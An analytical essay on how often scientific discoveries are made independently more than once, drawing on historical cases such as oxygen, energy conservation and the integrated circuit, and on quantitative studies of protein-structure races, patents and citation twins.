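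Sleeping beauties are better evidence about how well scientists read the literature than about whether anyone else could have had the idea. Pearson's paper described what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few. Harold Hotelling developed the method again about thirty years later, in 1933, and statisticians used it widely while Pearson's paper had few readers. Before counting a sleeping beauty as a singleton, somebody would have to check whether anyone else made the same discovery while the paper was neglected.

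Long-neglected papers are more damaging to the belief that scientists quickly take up good ideas. Recognising the value of a finished paper should be easier than having the idea. If experts sometimes fail to recognise it for fifty years, we shouldn't assume that they will always come up with the idea themselves.

### Communities cut off from each other

Wars and political divisions come closer to a real experiment. If two groups of scientists start with the same knowledge and then stop communicating, neither can keep the other from making a discovery by publishing it first. The groups should keep making mostly the same discoveries if discoveries are inevitable, but increasingly different ones if many discoveries depend on a few people.

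The First World War split science in this way. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the war and the later boycott of scientists from Germany and the other Central Powers. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences largely stopped. Clancy reports that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent.

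Iaria and colleagues translated paper titles into English and used software to measure how similar their topics were, to see whether the two sides still worked on the same things. They compared each paper with the five most similar titles from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as close to its nearest matches from Germany and its allies as to its nearest American ones. During the war, the similarity to enemy papers fell year after year. It stopped falling once journals began to circulate again, but it didn't fully recover.

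Scientists also suffered from losing access to foreign work. Iaria and colleagues found that those who had relied on the best research from abroad went on to publish fewer papers in top journals than those who had relied on the best research from home. They also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 percent. If colleagues at home could have quickly made the same discoveries, losing access to the foreign work should have done less harm.

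This is a problem for Kroeber's claim that others would have made a missing discovery "immediately", but a much smaller one for Merton's claim that they would have made it eventually. Even if λ were as high as 0.1 for every idea on the other side, scientists would have found only about a third of those ideas in four years of war. The war also gave scientists on each side new military problems and different shortages, which could have made their topics diverge even if the mail had kept running. We can also tell from paper titles what scientists were working on, but not whether they reached the same important results.

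The Cold War lasted much longer. Clancy describes a study by Borjas and Doran (2012) of American mathematics before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. From the 1930s, Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted brilliant students. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a problem that David Hilbert had set in 1900 and opened up a new branch of geometry. Borjas and Doran found that Americans did far less in these areas than the size of their mathematical community would suggest, and they attribute this to the lack of an American Kolmogorov and Arnold.

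They also quote a newspaper interview with the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years. He had asked "everyone in America who had any chance of knowing" how to solve it. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. This is some of the best evidence that an idea can go unfound for decades, because a capable person wanted the answer and looked hard for it while the necessary work existed in another country.

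Still, this is one story, and a newspaper is more likely to print it than one about a mathematician who found nothing new in the Soviet journals. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American citations to Soviet work rose sharply, which suggests that Americans had been missing a lot. But Clancy notes that the total output of mathematics and the citations it received changed little. If the Soviets had held many major results that Americans had not found, we might expect a larger change.

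A difference in specialities also does not prove that the two sides missed each other's main results. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently founded the theory of NP-completeness in the early 1970s, when each showed that certain search problems are as hard as any in a very large class. The separation was also incomplete. Some Soviet work reached the West, and Americans who knew that Moscow was far ahead in a subject may have chosen to work on something else. Finally, each side had less time to rediscover the other's later results. By 1990, Americans had had forty years to rediscover a Soviet theorem of 1950, but only five to rediscover one of 1985. With a λ of 0.05, their chances of having done so would have been 87 percent and 23 percent respectively.

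Both episodes suggest that cutting scientists off from each other changes what they work on, and that they don't automatically replace what they have lost. We can't tell from either how many important discoveries would never have been made. To find out, somebody would need to compare the major results on each side one by one.

### Impact and time gained

Even a discovery that changed the world may not have depended much on who made it. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a post on a progress studies forum, illustrates this with oxygen, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered independently in 1774. The discovery had an enormous *impact*, meaning influence on later work. But if Scheele had never lived, chemists would still have learned about oxygen from Priestley two years later. In the post's sense, the *value* of Scheele's discovery depends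 on how much sooner the world knew about oxygen because of him.

Crediting Scheele with bringing the discovery of oxygen forward by two years is probably too generous. His book on it didn't appear until 1777, after Priestley had published, so he didn't bring the discovery forward for most chemists. The relevant measure is how much earlier other people can use the idea, which depends on when the finder makes it public.

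Priestley and Scheele also misunderstood the gas they had found, because both explained it in terms of phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from things as they burned. Antoine Lavoisier recognised oxygen as an element and used it to explain burning. Two people found the gas within a couple of years, but we can't infer from that how long chemists would have waited for the explanation without Lavoisier.

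By contrast, the post suggests that Richard Montague's idea of applying tools from logic to the meaning of ordinary language might have come much later without him, because linguists weren't using those tools and he came from another field. On this measure, Montague may have done more than Scheele, even though far fewer people have heard of Montague grammar than of oxygen.

One commenter on the post objected that a second discovery isn't wasted. Two groups that each worked out an idea themselves understand it better than a group that has only read about it, and they may develop it in different directions. Multiples are also useful to historians. If three people made the same discovery, the knowledge they all had beforehand may have been necessary for it, and what the least informed of them knew was evidently enough.

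Even a small gain in time can matter. Wentworth wonders whether ten years might be close to the most that anyone has gained. A contributor to his discussion imagines a series of important discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and is worth a billion dollars a year. Making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year, which adds a billion dollars every year for as long as the series continues. But this works only if the lack of the previous discovery was all that held up each one. If the next step also needs an instrument that nobody will build for another five years, the year gained will be lost.

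## The case that visible importance decides

If Clancy is correct, Merton's account fits ideas that looked important in advance and so drew many people to work on them, while Wentworth's fits many of the rest. Little is usually lost when nobody pursues an idea that looks minor, because most such ideas are minor, but Clancy worries about the few that turn out to matter a great deal.

To illustrate the difference, he gives a typical idea a discovery rate λ of 2 or 3 percent a year and an important one a rate of 10 percent, a figure he assumes rather than measures. After twenty years, the typical idea would probably still be unpublished, while the important one would have only a 12 percent chance of being unpublished.

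Stainless steel fits this view well, because everyone who used steel knew that it rusted. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter notes that seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel independently. By contrast, Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that inventions with only one finder often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Nobody can search for an accident, but other people may have the same one. Many laboratories owned the kind of tube Wilhelm Röntgen was using when he stumbled on X-rays in 1895, so somebody else would probably have noticed them before long.

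### Scoring proteins before anyone solves them

A proper test needs a measure of how important each idea looked before anyone worked on it. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, comes closest to providing one. Researchers usually grow a crystal of a protein, fire X-rays at it and work out from the resulting pattern where the atoms are. Journals require them to upload the finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, a repository that keeps it confidential until publication, or for a year if they never publish.

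In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to study 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. They collected facts that a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, its source organism, the gene that encodes it and the number of papers that already mentioned it. They then used a statistical method to select, from over 4,000 such variables, those that best predicted how highly the resulting paper would rank by citations in its first three years. They call this predicted rank the protein's *potential*. Human proteins and proteins that many earlier papers had discussed tended to score highly.

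They then looked for races, cases where a second team had uploaded its own structure of the same or a closely related protein before the first team's became public, so the second team could not have copied the first. Among ordinary academic and industrial teams, a protein at the 10th percentile of potential had about a 6 percent chance of being in a race. At the 90th percentile, the chance was 3.8 percentage points higher, an increase of more than 60 percent.

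This is good evidence that visible importance attracts rivals, but the effect is smaller than in Clancy's example. There, an important idea is about four times as likely as a typical one to be found in a given year, while Hill and Stein's most promising proteins were less than twice as likely as the least promising to be in a race. Even among the most promising, nearly nine in ten had no rival that close to finishing.

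The true effect may well be larger. Hill and Stein could not see teams that gave up before uploading anything, and there may have been more of these where competition was fiercest. Their sample also contains only proteins that at least one team solved. The protein database UniProt listed over 120 million proteins, while the Protein Data Bank held fewer than 150,000 structures, many of them repeats. Most proteins that looked unimportant had not been solved, so they were left out of the comparison.

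Clancy also cites a much larger difference from this research. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. But later submissions aren't necessarily independent discoveries. Some are replications, and others are new studies of related proteins from different organisms, as Hill and Stein explain in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). The figure shows that important proteins attract more work, much of it by people who had seen the first structure.

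It is also hard to tell in advance which proteins will matter. Hill and Stein's predictions account for only about 18 percent of the variation in how papers ranked. Scientists presumably know things about a protein that the database doesn't record, and some of the variation reflects who wrote the paper and how well. But there was probably some that nobody could have predicted. If so, some discoveries may prove important only in retrospect, even in a field whose targets are unusually easy to list.

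### Why rivals make scientists hurry

Hill and Stein explain the pattern with a model of two scientists who have the same idea and can't see each other's progress. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, which in structural biology mostly means growing a usable crystal. Investing more makes success likelier. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work before publishing. If she spends time m, the project is worth

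e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

P is the project's potential and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time but by less and less. The first term discounts later rewards at a rate r. The scientist finishes first with probability π. If she does, she receives a share a of the project's value as credit. Otherwise she receives a smaller share, b.

Because P multiplies everything else, it has no direct effect on the best time to publish. A scientist who was certain to be alone would spend just as long on an important protein as on an unimportant one. But when P is high, both scientists invest more in getting started, so each is more likely to face a rival. Every extra month of work then increases the risk of coming second, so both publish sooner. They hurry most when the first finisher gets much more credit than the second and when they expect to have started at about the same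 time.

The records fit this account. Getting from X-ray data to upload took nearly two years, but about two and a half months less for high-potential structures than for low-potential ones. High-potential structures also scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index that combined the sharpness of the data, the model's fit to data held back for checking, and the number of physically implausible angles in the model.

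The difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain little of the fall in quality. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty, reduced the effect by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary teams with structural genomics groups, which aim to solve a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. These groups had less reason to race, and the quality of their structures fell less as potential rose. The difference between the two kinds of team suggests that competition makes ordinary teams finish high-potential structures over four months sooner and lowers the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

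An important result can therefore be worth redoing after publication. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but the best version of a structure appeared on average 4.1 years after the first. Improving a structure usually meant running a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

The structural genomics groups also did work that competing scientists tend to leave undone. On average, about two papers had discussed a protein before these groups solved its structure, compared with nearly seven for proteins solved by other teams. The genomics groups' structures also made later ones easier to solve. Governments had to fund much of this work separately, because scientists competing for citations had little reason to choose such proteins.

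The number of finders also depends on how scientists treat one another. In early structural biology, a team that announced it had crystallised a protein could expect other teams not to work on that protein's structure. So an important structure might have had only one finder even though several teams could have solved it. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

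### Are twice-found results cited more because they were found twice?

A simpler comparison also supports this case. Clancy, citing Hill and Stein's 2020 draft on scooping, reports that papers on proteins with several finders received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins with one finder. But these citations came after the discoveries, and having several finders may itself have increased them, perhaps because a second paper makes the first more credible or draws attention to both.

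A second paper also competes for citations. Stein (2021), in *Essays on the Economics of Science and Innovation*, estimates that the beaten team's paper receives about 45 percent of the pair's citations. If the two papers average 26 citations each, the loser gets about 23, still more than the 17 for a paper with no rival. So these proteins received more attention per paper even when two teams shared it, although we can't tell from this whether importance or publicity was responsible.

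Predicted potential is better evidence, because a second discovery can't change what was known about a protein before either team began. Publicity could still affect it only through the actual citations on which Hill and Stein trained their predictions. If being found twice brings extra citations, features that attract rivals would look like signs of importance. But even if duplication caused the whole gap of nine citations, a 3.8-percentage-point difference in the chance of a race would add only about a third of a citation on average. That is too little to explain why the predicted citation rank is the 63rd percentile for a typical high-potential paper and the 31st for a low-potential one.

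The other evidence is weaker. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to say that someone had anticipated their work at some point, even after he adjusted for how many papers they had published. But he compared scientists rather than ideas, and a much-cited chemist may have been anticipated on one of his least important projects.

Clancy also describes a study by Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Patents that examiners later used to reject another application as not new were more valuable by several measures, including how often other patents cited them, whether their owners kept paying the renewal fees, and whether they ended up in court. However, these measures all reflect how valuable a patent proved, so they don't establish whether the invention looked valuable beforehand. Some of the later applicants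 may also have been adapting a successful invention they had read about, which would make valuable patents block more applications even if nobody had reinvented anything.

### When nobody has listed the problems

Structural biologists can choose from a list of proteins whose structures nobody has solved. They largely agree on which ones matter, and two teams that solve the same protein should get nearly the same answer. Hill and Stein say a project's potential will attract competition only where researchers agree about that potential and can forecast it. They expect potential to matter less where the search has little structure, or where scientists are trying to open new lines of inquiry.

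They also surveyed scientists in other fields. Respondents imagined a project with promising early results and were told, at random, to expect publication in either a top journal or a middling one. Among 309 structural biologists, those imagining the top journal put the chance that another team was doing very similar work at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for the rest. The top-journal group also gave higher estimates in every other field surveyed, from ecology to social psychology, but the difference was unusually large among structural biologists.

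These answers suggest that scientists in many fields associate importance with competition. But the question covered only projects with a defined problem and preliminary results, so the answers aren't evidence about what happens when somebody must first think of the problem. The question also measured scientists' beliefs about their rivals rather than the actual number of rivals.

In less orderly fields, researchers can study the same question without duplicating each other's results. In their companion paper, Hill and Stein give the example of economists who study how the minimum wage affects employment. These economists use different methods and settings, so the first to publish doesn't necessarily scoop the others. A field like this could have many people working on its important questions and still produce few multiples.

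Several engineers reached versions of Shannon's capacity formula, which answered a question they already had. But his general theory answered a new question that few people, if any, were asking. This fits Clancy's view if we apply it to problems that people have already formulated, since others can't see a problem's importance before then.

### What would count against it

The view could become impossible to refute, because we can always say afterward that a finding's importance was visible if two people made it and wasn't if only one did. Kroeber's appeal to whether the world was "ready" had the same weakness. Hill and Stein avoid it by calculating potential from facts that predate the work. In another field, researchers could rate open problems and proposed approaches, and someone could check years later which had attracted several finders. If the low-rated ideas had second finders as often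 as the high-rated ones, Clancy would be wrong.

Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and found multiple efforts behind 105 of them, counting failed attempts and workable descriptions as well as successes. His list includes inventions and discoveries whose importance people recognised only later, so he suggests that Clancy's worry about such ideas may be exaggerated. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't separate them from those whose importance was recognised at the time.

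The overall rate could hide a large difference between inventions that looked important in advance and those that didn't. Suppose half looked important and 80 percent of those had multiple efforts. Only about 31 percent of the other half would then need to have had multiple efforts for the total to reach 105. The list also leaves out any invention that would have proved important but that nobody made, which is the worst case Clancy has in mind.

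Potter cites electrical induction, the production of a current by a changing magnetic field, as a discovery that people recognised as important only later. Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry discovered it independently in the early 1830s, which seems to count against Clancy's argument. But physicists had known since 1820 that a current could move a magnet, and several were looking for the reverse effect. Although they couldn't have foreseen power stations, they could see that the question mattered to physics. A problem attracts researchers when it matters to the people able to work on it, and how much it matters to them can differ greatly from how much it matters to everybody else.

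Mendel's laws are a harder case, because nobody else found them for 35 years even though breeders wanted to understand inheritance. Clancy could reply that the question looked important but Mendel's method did not. That is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from the view. Hundreds of people may work on a famous question and still leave a good approach untried because it doesn't look promising to any of them.

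An obviously important goal can take decades to reach even when many people pursue it. Potter notes that inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. Farmers could easily see the value of a machine that harvested grain, but it was hard to build. The discovery rate depends on how difficult an idea is as well as on how many people want it.

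## How often discoveries are made more than once

To estimate how common multiples are, researchers have to decide when two people have found the same thing and whether they found it independently. The thirty or so British attempts to build a mechanical reaper, for example, could count as attempts at one invention or as separate machines. Researchers have made these decisions in different ways, and their estimates range from about 0.02 percent to more than 5 percent.

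### When two inventions are the same

Lists of multiples usually identify an invention by a short name, such as the typewriter or the trolley car. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that names like these cover inventions that serve the same purpose but work differently, so the lists mix real duplicates with rival solutions to one problem. The historian Edward Constant raised a similar difficulty in a 1978 study of steam turbines and water wheels.

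The integrated circuit, one of the famous cases in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, counts as a multiple invention under some descriptions but not others. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both filed patents for it in 1959. If an integrated circuit is a set of electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor, both men invented it. But Kilby joined the components of his first circuits with fine wires attached by hand, while Noyce laid metal connections directly onto the chip, which made mass production practical. If the invention is a chip with built-in connections, only Noyce invented it. Their companies argued about this for years, until an American appeals court ruled in 1969 that Kilby's application had not described Noyce's kind of connection.

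Whether two inventions count as the same depends on how much detail we use to describe them, so a critic of multiples can always add detail until no two match, and a defender can always remove it until they do. The right amount depends on the question. A coarse description is enough to judge whether the world would have had integrated circuits without Kilby. Someone worried about being scooped needs a finer one, because they care whether another person's publication would leave them with little to add, and Noyce still had a great deal to add after Kilby.

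Mathematicians may be able to avoid some of this trouble by counting individual theorems instead of whole theories, as Whitty (2018) suggests in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*. It is hard to say exactly what Newton and Leibniz both discovered, but Kazimierz Kuratowski's theorem about which networks one can draw on a flat page without lines crossing is the same theorem whoever proves it. Orrin Frink and Paul Smith proved it in the United States at about the same time as Kuratowski did in Europe. Even theorems don't always match exactly, though. Whitty describes Levin's result on hard search problems as only roughly equivalent to Cook's, and Anton Kotzig, working independently of two Americans, proved a restricted version of their important theorem about flows through networks.

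### Twelve discoverers of energy conservation

The best-studied example of simultaneous discovery is the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form but its total stays the same. According to Kipnis (2008), the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve discoverers in 1959 and dated their work between 1830 and 1850.

The twelve people credited with discovering energy conservation made claims that differed in scope and precision. Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz stated a general principle and quantified it. Sadi Carnot and several others concluded that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate, which is only part of the principle. Michael Faraday and others argued more loosely that heat, electricity and motion were forms of a single power.

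Kuhn knew this. In a passage that Whitty quotes, he described the episode as the "rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" of the theory of energy conservation, not as its simultaneous discovery. So a list could fairly credit the principle to twelve people, or four, or perhaps nobody before the theory was complete.

Calling the discovery simultaneous is also an exaggeration. Bowler and Morus (2020) say it took about thirty years, from the mid-1820s to the mid-1850s, which is long enough for one person's work to reach another. Kuhn explained the clustering by what the discoverers had in common, including an interest in engines and access to new processes that converted one kind of power into another.

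*Kuhn Revisited*, a talk at a history of science meeting in Edinburgh in July 2026, extended the list to twenty. According to its abstract, these people had grasped essential parts of the concept for themselves. But nearly all of them had been in contact with some of the others or had known of their relevant work, and Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 had circulated much more widely than historians believed. The longer list is therefore weaker evidence that people were reaching the idea separately, though it may look like stronger evidence that the idea was in the air.

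### Degrees of independence

Independence is also a matter of degree, and Whitty gives examples from nearly the whole range. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that arises when adding powers of whole numbers, are at one extreme. They appeared in a book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713, both published posthumously. Historians who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were genuinely independent.

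At the other extreme, Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson proved the same theorem in algebra while they were working at the same institution and in close contact. Each may have needed to talk with the other more than he needed the other's proof.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman both proved the same conjecture, which was more than fifty years old, using the same inequality from the 1930s. In 2013, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard both advanced work on the gaps between prime numbers, after three other mathematicians had broken a long stalemate in 2005. Both cases count as multiples, but the second suggests that a published breakthrough can make a problem much easier for everyone at once. The problem may then be solved twice within months, after decades without a solution.

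### Asking scientists

Surveying an ordinary sample of scientists is one way to look beyond the famous cases. Clancy reports that in Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already anticipated their current research. Clancy reasons that if the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk of being anticipated over a whole project would be about 2.5 percent.

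In this survey, two findings counted as the same if the scientist who had been beaten to the result thought so. That could make the figure too high, since someone who has just spent a year on a related but different discovery may see a rival's paper as the same one. But a scientist who dropped a project after reading a rival's paper would no longer call it current research, which would make the figure too low. The second error is probably larger, because dropping the work is an obvious response to being beaten.

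As a rough check, 63 percent of respondents said that somebody had anticipated them at least once in their careers. At a risk of 2.5 percent per project, respondents would each need to have completed about 39 projects to reach that share. If the typical respondent had completed only 20, the risk per project must have been closer to 5 percent.

Only 16 percent of respondents reported being beaten to a result more than once. If the risk had been the same for every project, the figure should have been about 26 percent, and higher if some scientists worked in more crowded fields than others. Respondents may have forgotten some occasions, or scientists who have been beaten once may choose less crowded problems afterwards.

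Worrying about being anticipated was far more common than being anticipated. According to the abstract of Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), about a third of the scientists were concerned that somebody would anticipate their current work, and young scientists were especially likely to worry.

### Counting finished proteins

Structural biology has records good enough to check such impressions. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, examined 67,297 projects in the Protein Data Bank from 1999 to 2017. They treated two proteins as the same if their amino acid chains were at least 50 percent similar. As in *Race to the Bottom*, they counted two teams as being in a race if both had deposited their structures before either structure became public.

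In one such race, a team at Irvine in California and another at Leiden in the Netherlands worked out the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. The Dutch team collected its X-ray data seven months earlier, but the Californians deposited their structure a week before the Dutch did and published it in *Science* while the Dutch manuscript was still under review. The Dutch team added a note that the other team's arrangement of the two proteins was essentially identical to its own. The teams had used different techniques, so a detailed enough description would count even these as separate discoveries, but both had plainly found the same answer.

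There were 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 projects, or 4.9 percent of the total. The losing projects alone made up 2.5 percent. In a slightly larger set of projects, Hill and Stein estimated the chance of being scooped at 2.9 percent, the same figure that Clancy took from their 2020 draft. The 2.9 percent figure measures how often someone else finishes first, while the 4.9 percent figure measures how often two teams finish the same work.

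This result is very close to the one from Hagstrom's survey, which Clancy finds encouraging. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two figures cover different periods. Hagstrom's covers a whole project, while Hill and Stein's covers only the time between deposit and publication, usually two to six months.

The protein figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of how often two teams work on the same structure. For projects with suitable dates, Hill and Stein also found 1,778 teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not deposited a structure when a rival's came out, compared with 979 that had deposited one. If that ratio held for all projects, the chance of being scooped at some point after collecting the data would be 7 or 8 percent. This estimate still leaves out teams that were trying to grow a crystal or that gave up.

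Hill and Stein also dropped races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart, and pairs of papers that a journal had published together. This was sensible for measuring the penalty for coming second, but it removes some of the most nearly simultaneous discoveries. The denominator lowers the figure further because it includes many later studies of already solved proteins, which could hardly have been in a race to be first. This is probably one reason races were more common in *Race to the Bottom*, where Hill and Stein started only from first structures.

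Structural biologists guessed a much higher figure. Hill and Stein asked them to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to estimate their chance of being scooped before publication. The average answer was 27 percent, while the figure for real projects chosen to resemble the imaginary one was 8.1 percent. Only 9 percent of the scientists who received the survey answered it, and those who worry most about rivals may have been most likely to reply. Hill and Stein point out that respondents may also have defined being scooped more broadly. A paper on a related question can spoil a project without containing the same structure.

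### Counting words, twin papers and patents

Painter and coauthors looked for duplicates in the vocabulary of evolutionary medicine, a field that applies evolutionary biology to health. Clancy explains that they built a dictionary of technical terms from papers published between 1991 and 2006, then looked for new terms in papers from 2007 to 2011. Most of the new terms came from other fields, so a duplicate usually meant that two papers had imported the same concept in the same year.

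Painter and coauthors' figure of 5.6 percent is probably too high as a measure of independent discovery. The same people may have written more than one of the papers that introduced a term, as Clancy mentions, and a December paper could have borrowed its term from one published in January. They then focused on terms that different people introduced in the same year and that papers used in every later year. Only five of the 197 duplicated terms met this standard.

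Michaël Bikard, a management researcher, used citations to look for discoveries made more than once. When scientists credit a discovery to two papers, they often cite both in the same bracket. Bikard searched the biomedical database PubMed for pairs that later authors frequently cited this way and found 10,927. The papers in each pair tended to use similar language and to come out at about the same time, often back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is one way editors recognise a joint discovery.

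PubMed contained about 29.3 million papers, so there was one pair for every 2,700 papers, a rate of just under 0.04 percent. This rate is far too low, because Bikard's method could not have detected a twin for most of the papers. Both papers in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing them together had to be available in full. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers met these conditions. The rate would be about 0.4 percent if one in ten did, and 3.7 percent if one in a hundred did.

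The method also misses lopsided races, because it finds no pair when the losing team never publishes or publishes a paper that hardly anyone cites. As a result, it tends to miss many of the cases that Hill and Stein included, though it catches the near-ties they left out.

The lowest estimate comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied first. When two applicants claimed essentially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to determine who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds count 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014, and Clancy divides that by about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period to get 0.02 percent.

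Clancy counted every decision as a case of independent invention, which slightly overstates the number because the patent office found no conflict in 3.5 percent of them. But the true rate is probably much higher, because the count includes only cases in which both inventors applied for patents, their claims overlapped closely, and somebody noticed. It misses inventors who gave up after finding an earlier patent and those who kept their inventions secret.

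Estimates based on other patent records are very different. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million patents and found that examiners later used about 14 percent of them to reject another application as not new. Many of those applicants had claimed too much at first and got their patent after narrowing the claim, so Clancy estimates how often such a rejection kept the applicant from getting a patent. In another large sample, examiners had rejected 56 percent of applications at some point for lack of novelty, and 32 percent of applications never became patents. If lack of novelty caused every one of those failures, it stopped 57 percent of the applications rejected for it, so the true share is at most 57 percent. Applying that share to the 14 percent gives 8 percent of patents.

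So the same patent system can yield a rate of 0.02 percent or one about 400 times as high, 8 percent. The higher figure covers a decade of later applications and may include adaptations as well as reinventions. Clancy rightly puts little weight on it, but the lower figure doesn't deserve much weight either.

### Comparing how later papers use a discovery

In November 1974, two teams led by the physicists Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue and cited each other. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that these mutual citations badly distort the disruption index, which Li and colleagues used to support Merton.

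The index gives a paper a high score if later authors cite it without citing its references. But when one co-discoverer cites the other, the other's paper becomes one of those references. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass cites one by François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached a similar conclusion independently. Later physicists often cited both papers, which makes it look as though they were still relying on older work. That single citation lowers the score of Higgs's paper from 0.28 to −0.27. Li and colleagues kept only papers that scored above 0.2, so they probably missed some of the clearest multiples.

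Kim and colleagues replaced the index with a method from language modelling. A language model can represent a word by a list of numbers, or *vector*, that reflects the words around it. The researchers similarly represented each paper i by two vectors that reflect its neighbours in the citation network. The past vector, p_i, reflects the work the paper builds on, and the future vector, f_i, reflects the work that builds on it.

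To train the vectors, a computer takes random walks backwards through the literature, moving from a paper to one of its references, then to one of that paper's references, and so on. It adjusts the numbers until they predict these walks as well as possible. The model gives the chance of reaching an older paper j soon after paper i as

Pr(j | i) = exp(f_j · p_i) / Σ_k exp(f_k · p_i)

The sum runs over all papers k, and the product f_j · p_i is large when the two vectors point in a similar direction. Training therefore pulls a paper's future vector towards the past vectors of the papers that cite it, directly or through a few steps. Two papers that later researchers use in the same way end up with similar future vectors, whether or not they cite each other.

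Kim and colleagues measure how disruptive a paper is by the angle between its own two vectors:

Δ_i = 1 − (f_i · p_i) / (|f_i| |p_i|)

The score is near zero if the paper's successors resemble its predecessors, and rises the more the two groups differ. Kim and colleagues examined the ten prizewinning or milestone papers on which their score and the disruption index disagreed most. Each involved either independent co-discoverers or a single team that had spread one result over two papers.

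To find new multiples, one study searched 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society for pairs that were published in the same year and had the closest future vectors. It found 18,417 pairs. These are only candidate multiples, because some papers would be each other's nearest neighbours even if no two physicists had ever made the same discovery.

They then examined the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Thirty-four were independent discoveries, meaning that the authors acknowledged the other team's work in the text or citations. Another 30 belonged to pairs by the same authors, and the remaining 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. So even among highly cited papers, where the method should work best, fewer than half of the candidates were independent discoveries.

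These figures don't establish an overall rate. The candidate pairs contain 11 percent of the papers in the database, which is a reasonable ceiling for what the method could find. The 34 confirmed cases are 0.01 percent of the database, which is certainly too low, since Kim and colleagues didn't check the other 36,000 or so candidate papers. If the share confirmed among the 80 they checked held for the rest, about 5 percent of the papers in the database would have an independent twin. But heavily cited papers may well be more likely to have a twin, and twins that physicists have already discussed are easier to confirm.

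Relying on acknowledgments can also miss duplicate discoveries. In the races Hill and Stein studied, only a third of the losing papers cited the winner, and fewer than 14 percent did when the two structures came out less than a month apart. If physicists behave at all similarly, some of the closest ties will contain no acknowledgment.

### Why the figures differ so much

| Measurement | What counts as the same | Denominator | Result | Likely error |
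|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey | The scientist thinks so | 1,947 scientists, asked about current work | 1.2% | Too low, because scientists drop projects |
| Hill and Stein | Amino acid chains at least 50% similar | About 67,900 protein projects | 2.9% scooped | Too low, because it covers only the last few months |
| Painter and coauthors | Same new term in the same year | 3,488 terms | 5.6% | Probably too high |
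| Bikard | Later authors often cite both in one bracket | 29.3 million papers | 0.04% | Far too low |
| Patent interferences | Two applicants claim essentially the same invention | 6.3 million applications | 0.02% | Far too low |
| Later patent rejections | A patent blocks a later application | 1.4 million patents, over ten years | Up to 8% | Unclear, because it includes copying and omits people who gave up |
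| Kim and colleagues, candidates | Later papers use both in a similar way | 332,518 physics papers | 11% of papers | Too high |
| Kim and colleagues, checked cases | Authors acknowledge an independent twin | 80 highly cited candidates | 34 papers | Not a rate for physics as a whole |

Much of the gap between 0.02 percent and 2.9 percent comes from the denominators. Hill and Stein counted only projects whose duplicates they could have detected, at least if the duplicates were nearly finished. Bikard's pairs and the patent interferences come from procedures that could detect only a small share of duplicates, but Clancy divided them by everything in the database, which makes the resulting rates too low.

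How often discoveries are duplicated also varies by field. In structural biology, where researchers largely agree on the open problems, 80 percent of those Hill and Stein surveyed rarely or never circulate their findings before journal publication. Because of this secrecy, two teams can easily finish the same project without knowing about each other. In a field where everyone posts early drafts, the same number of rivals would produce fewer finished duplicates.

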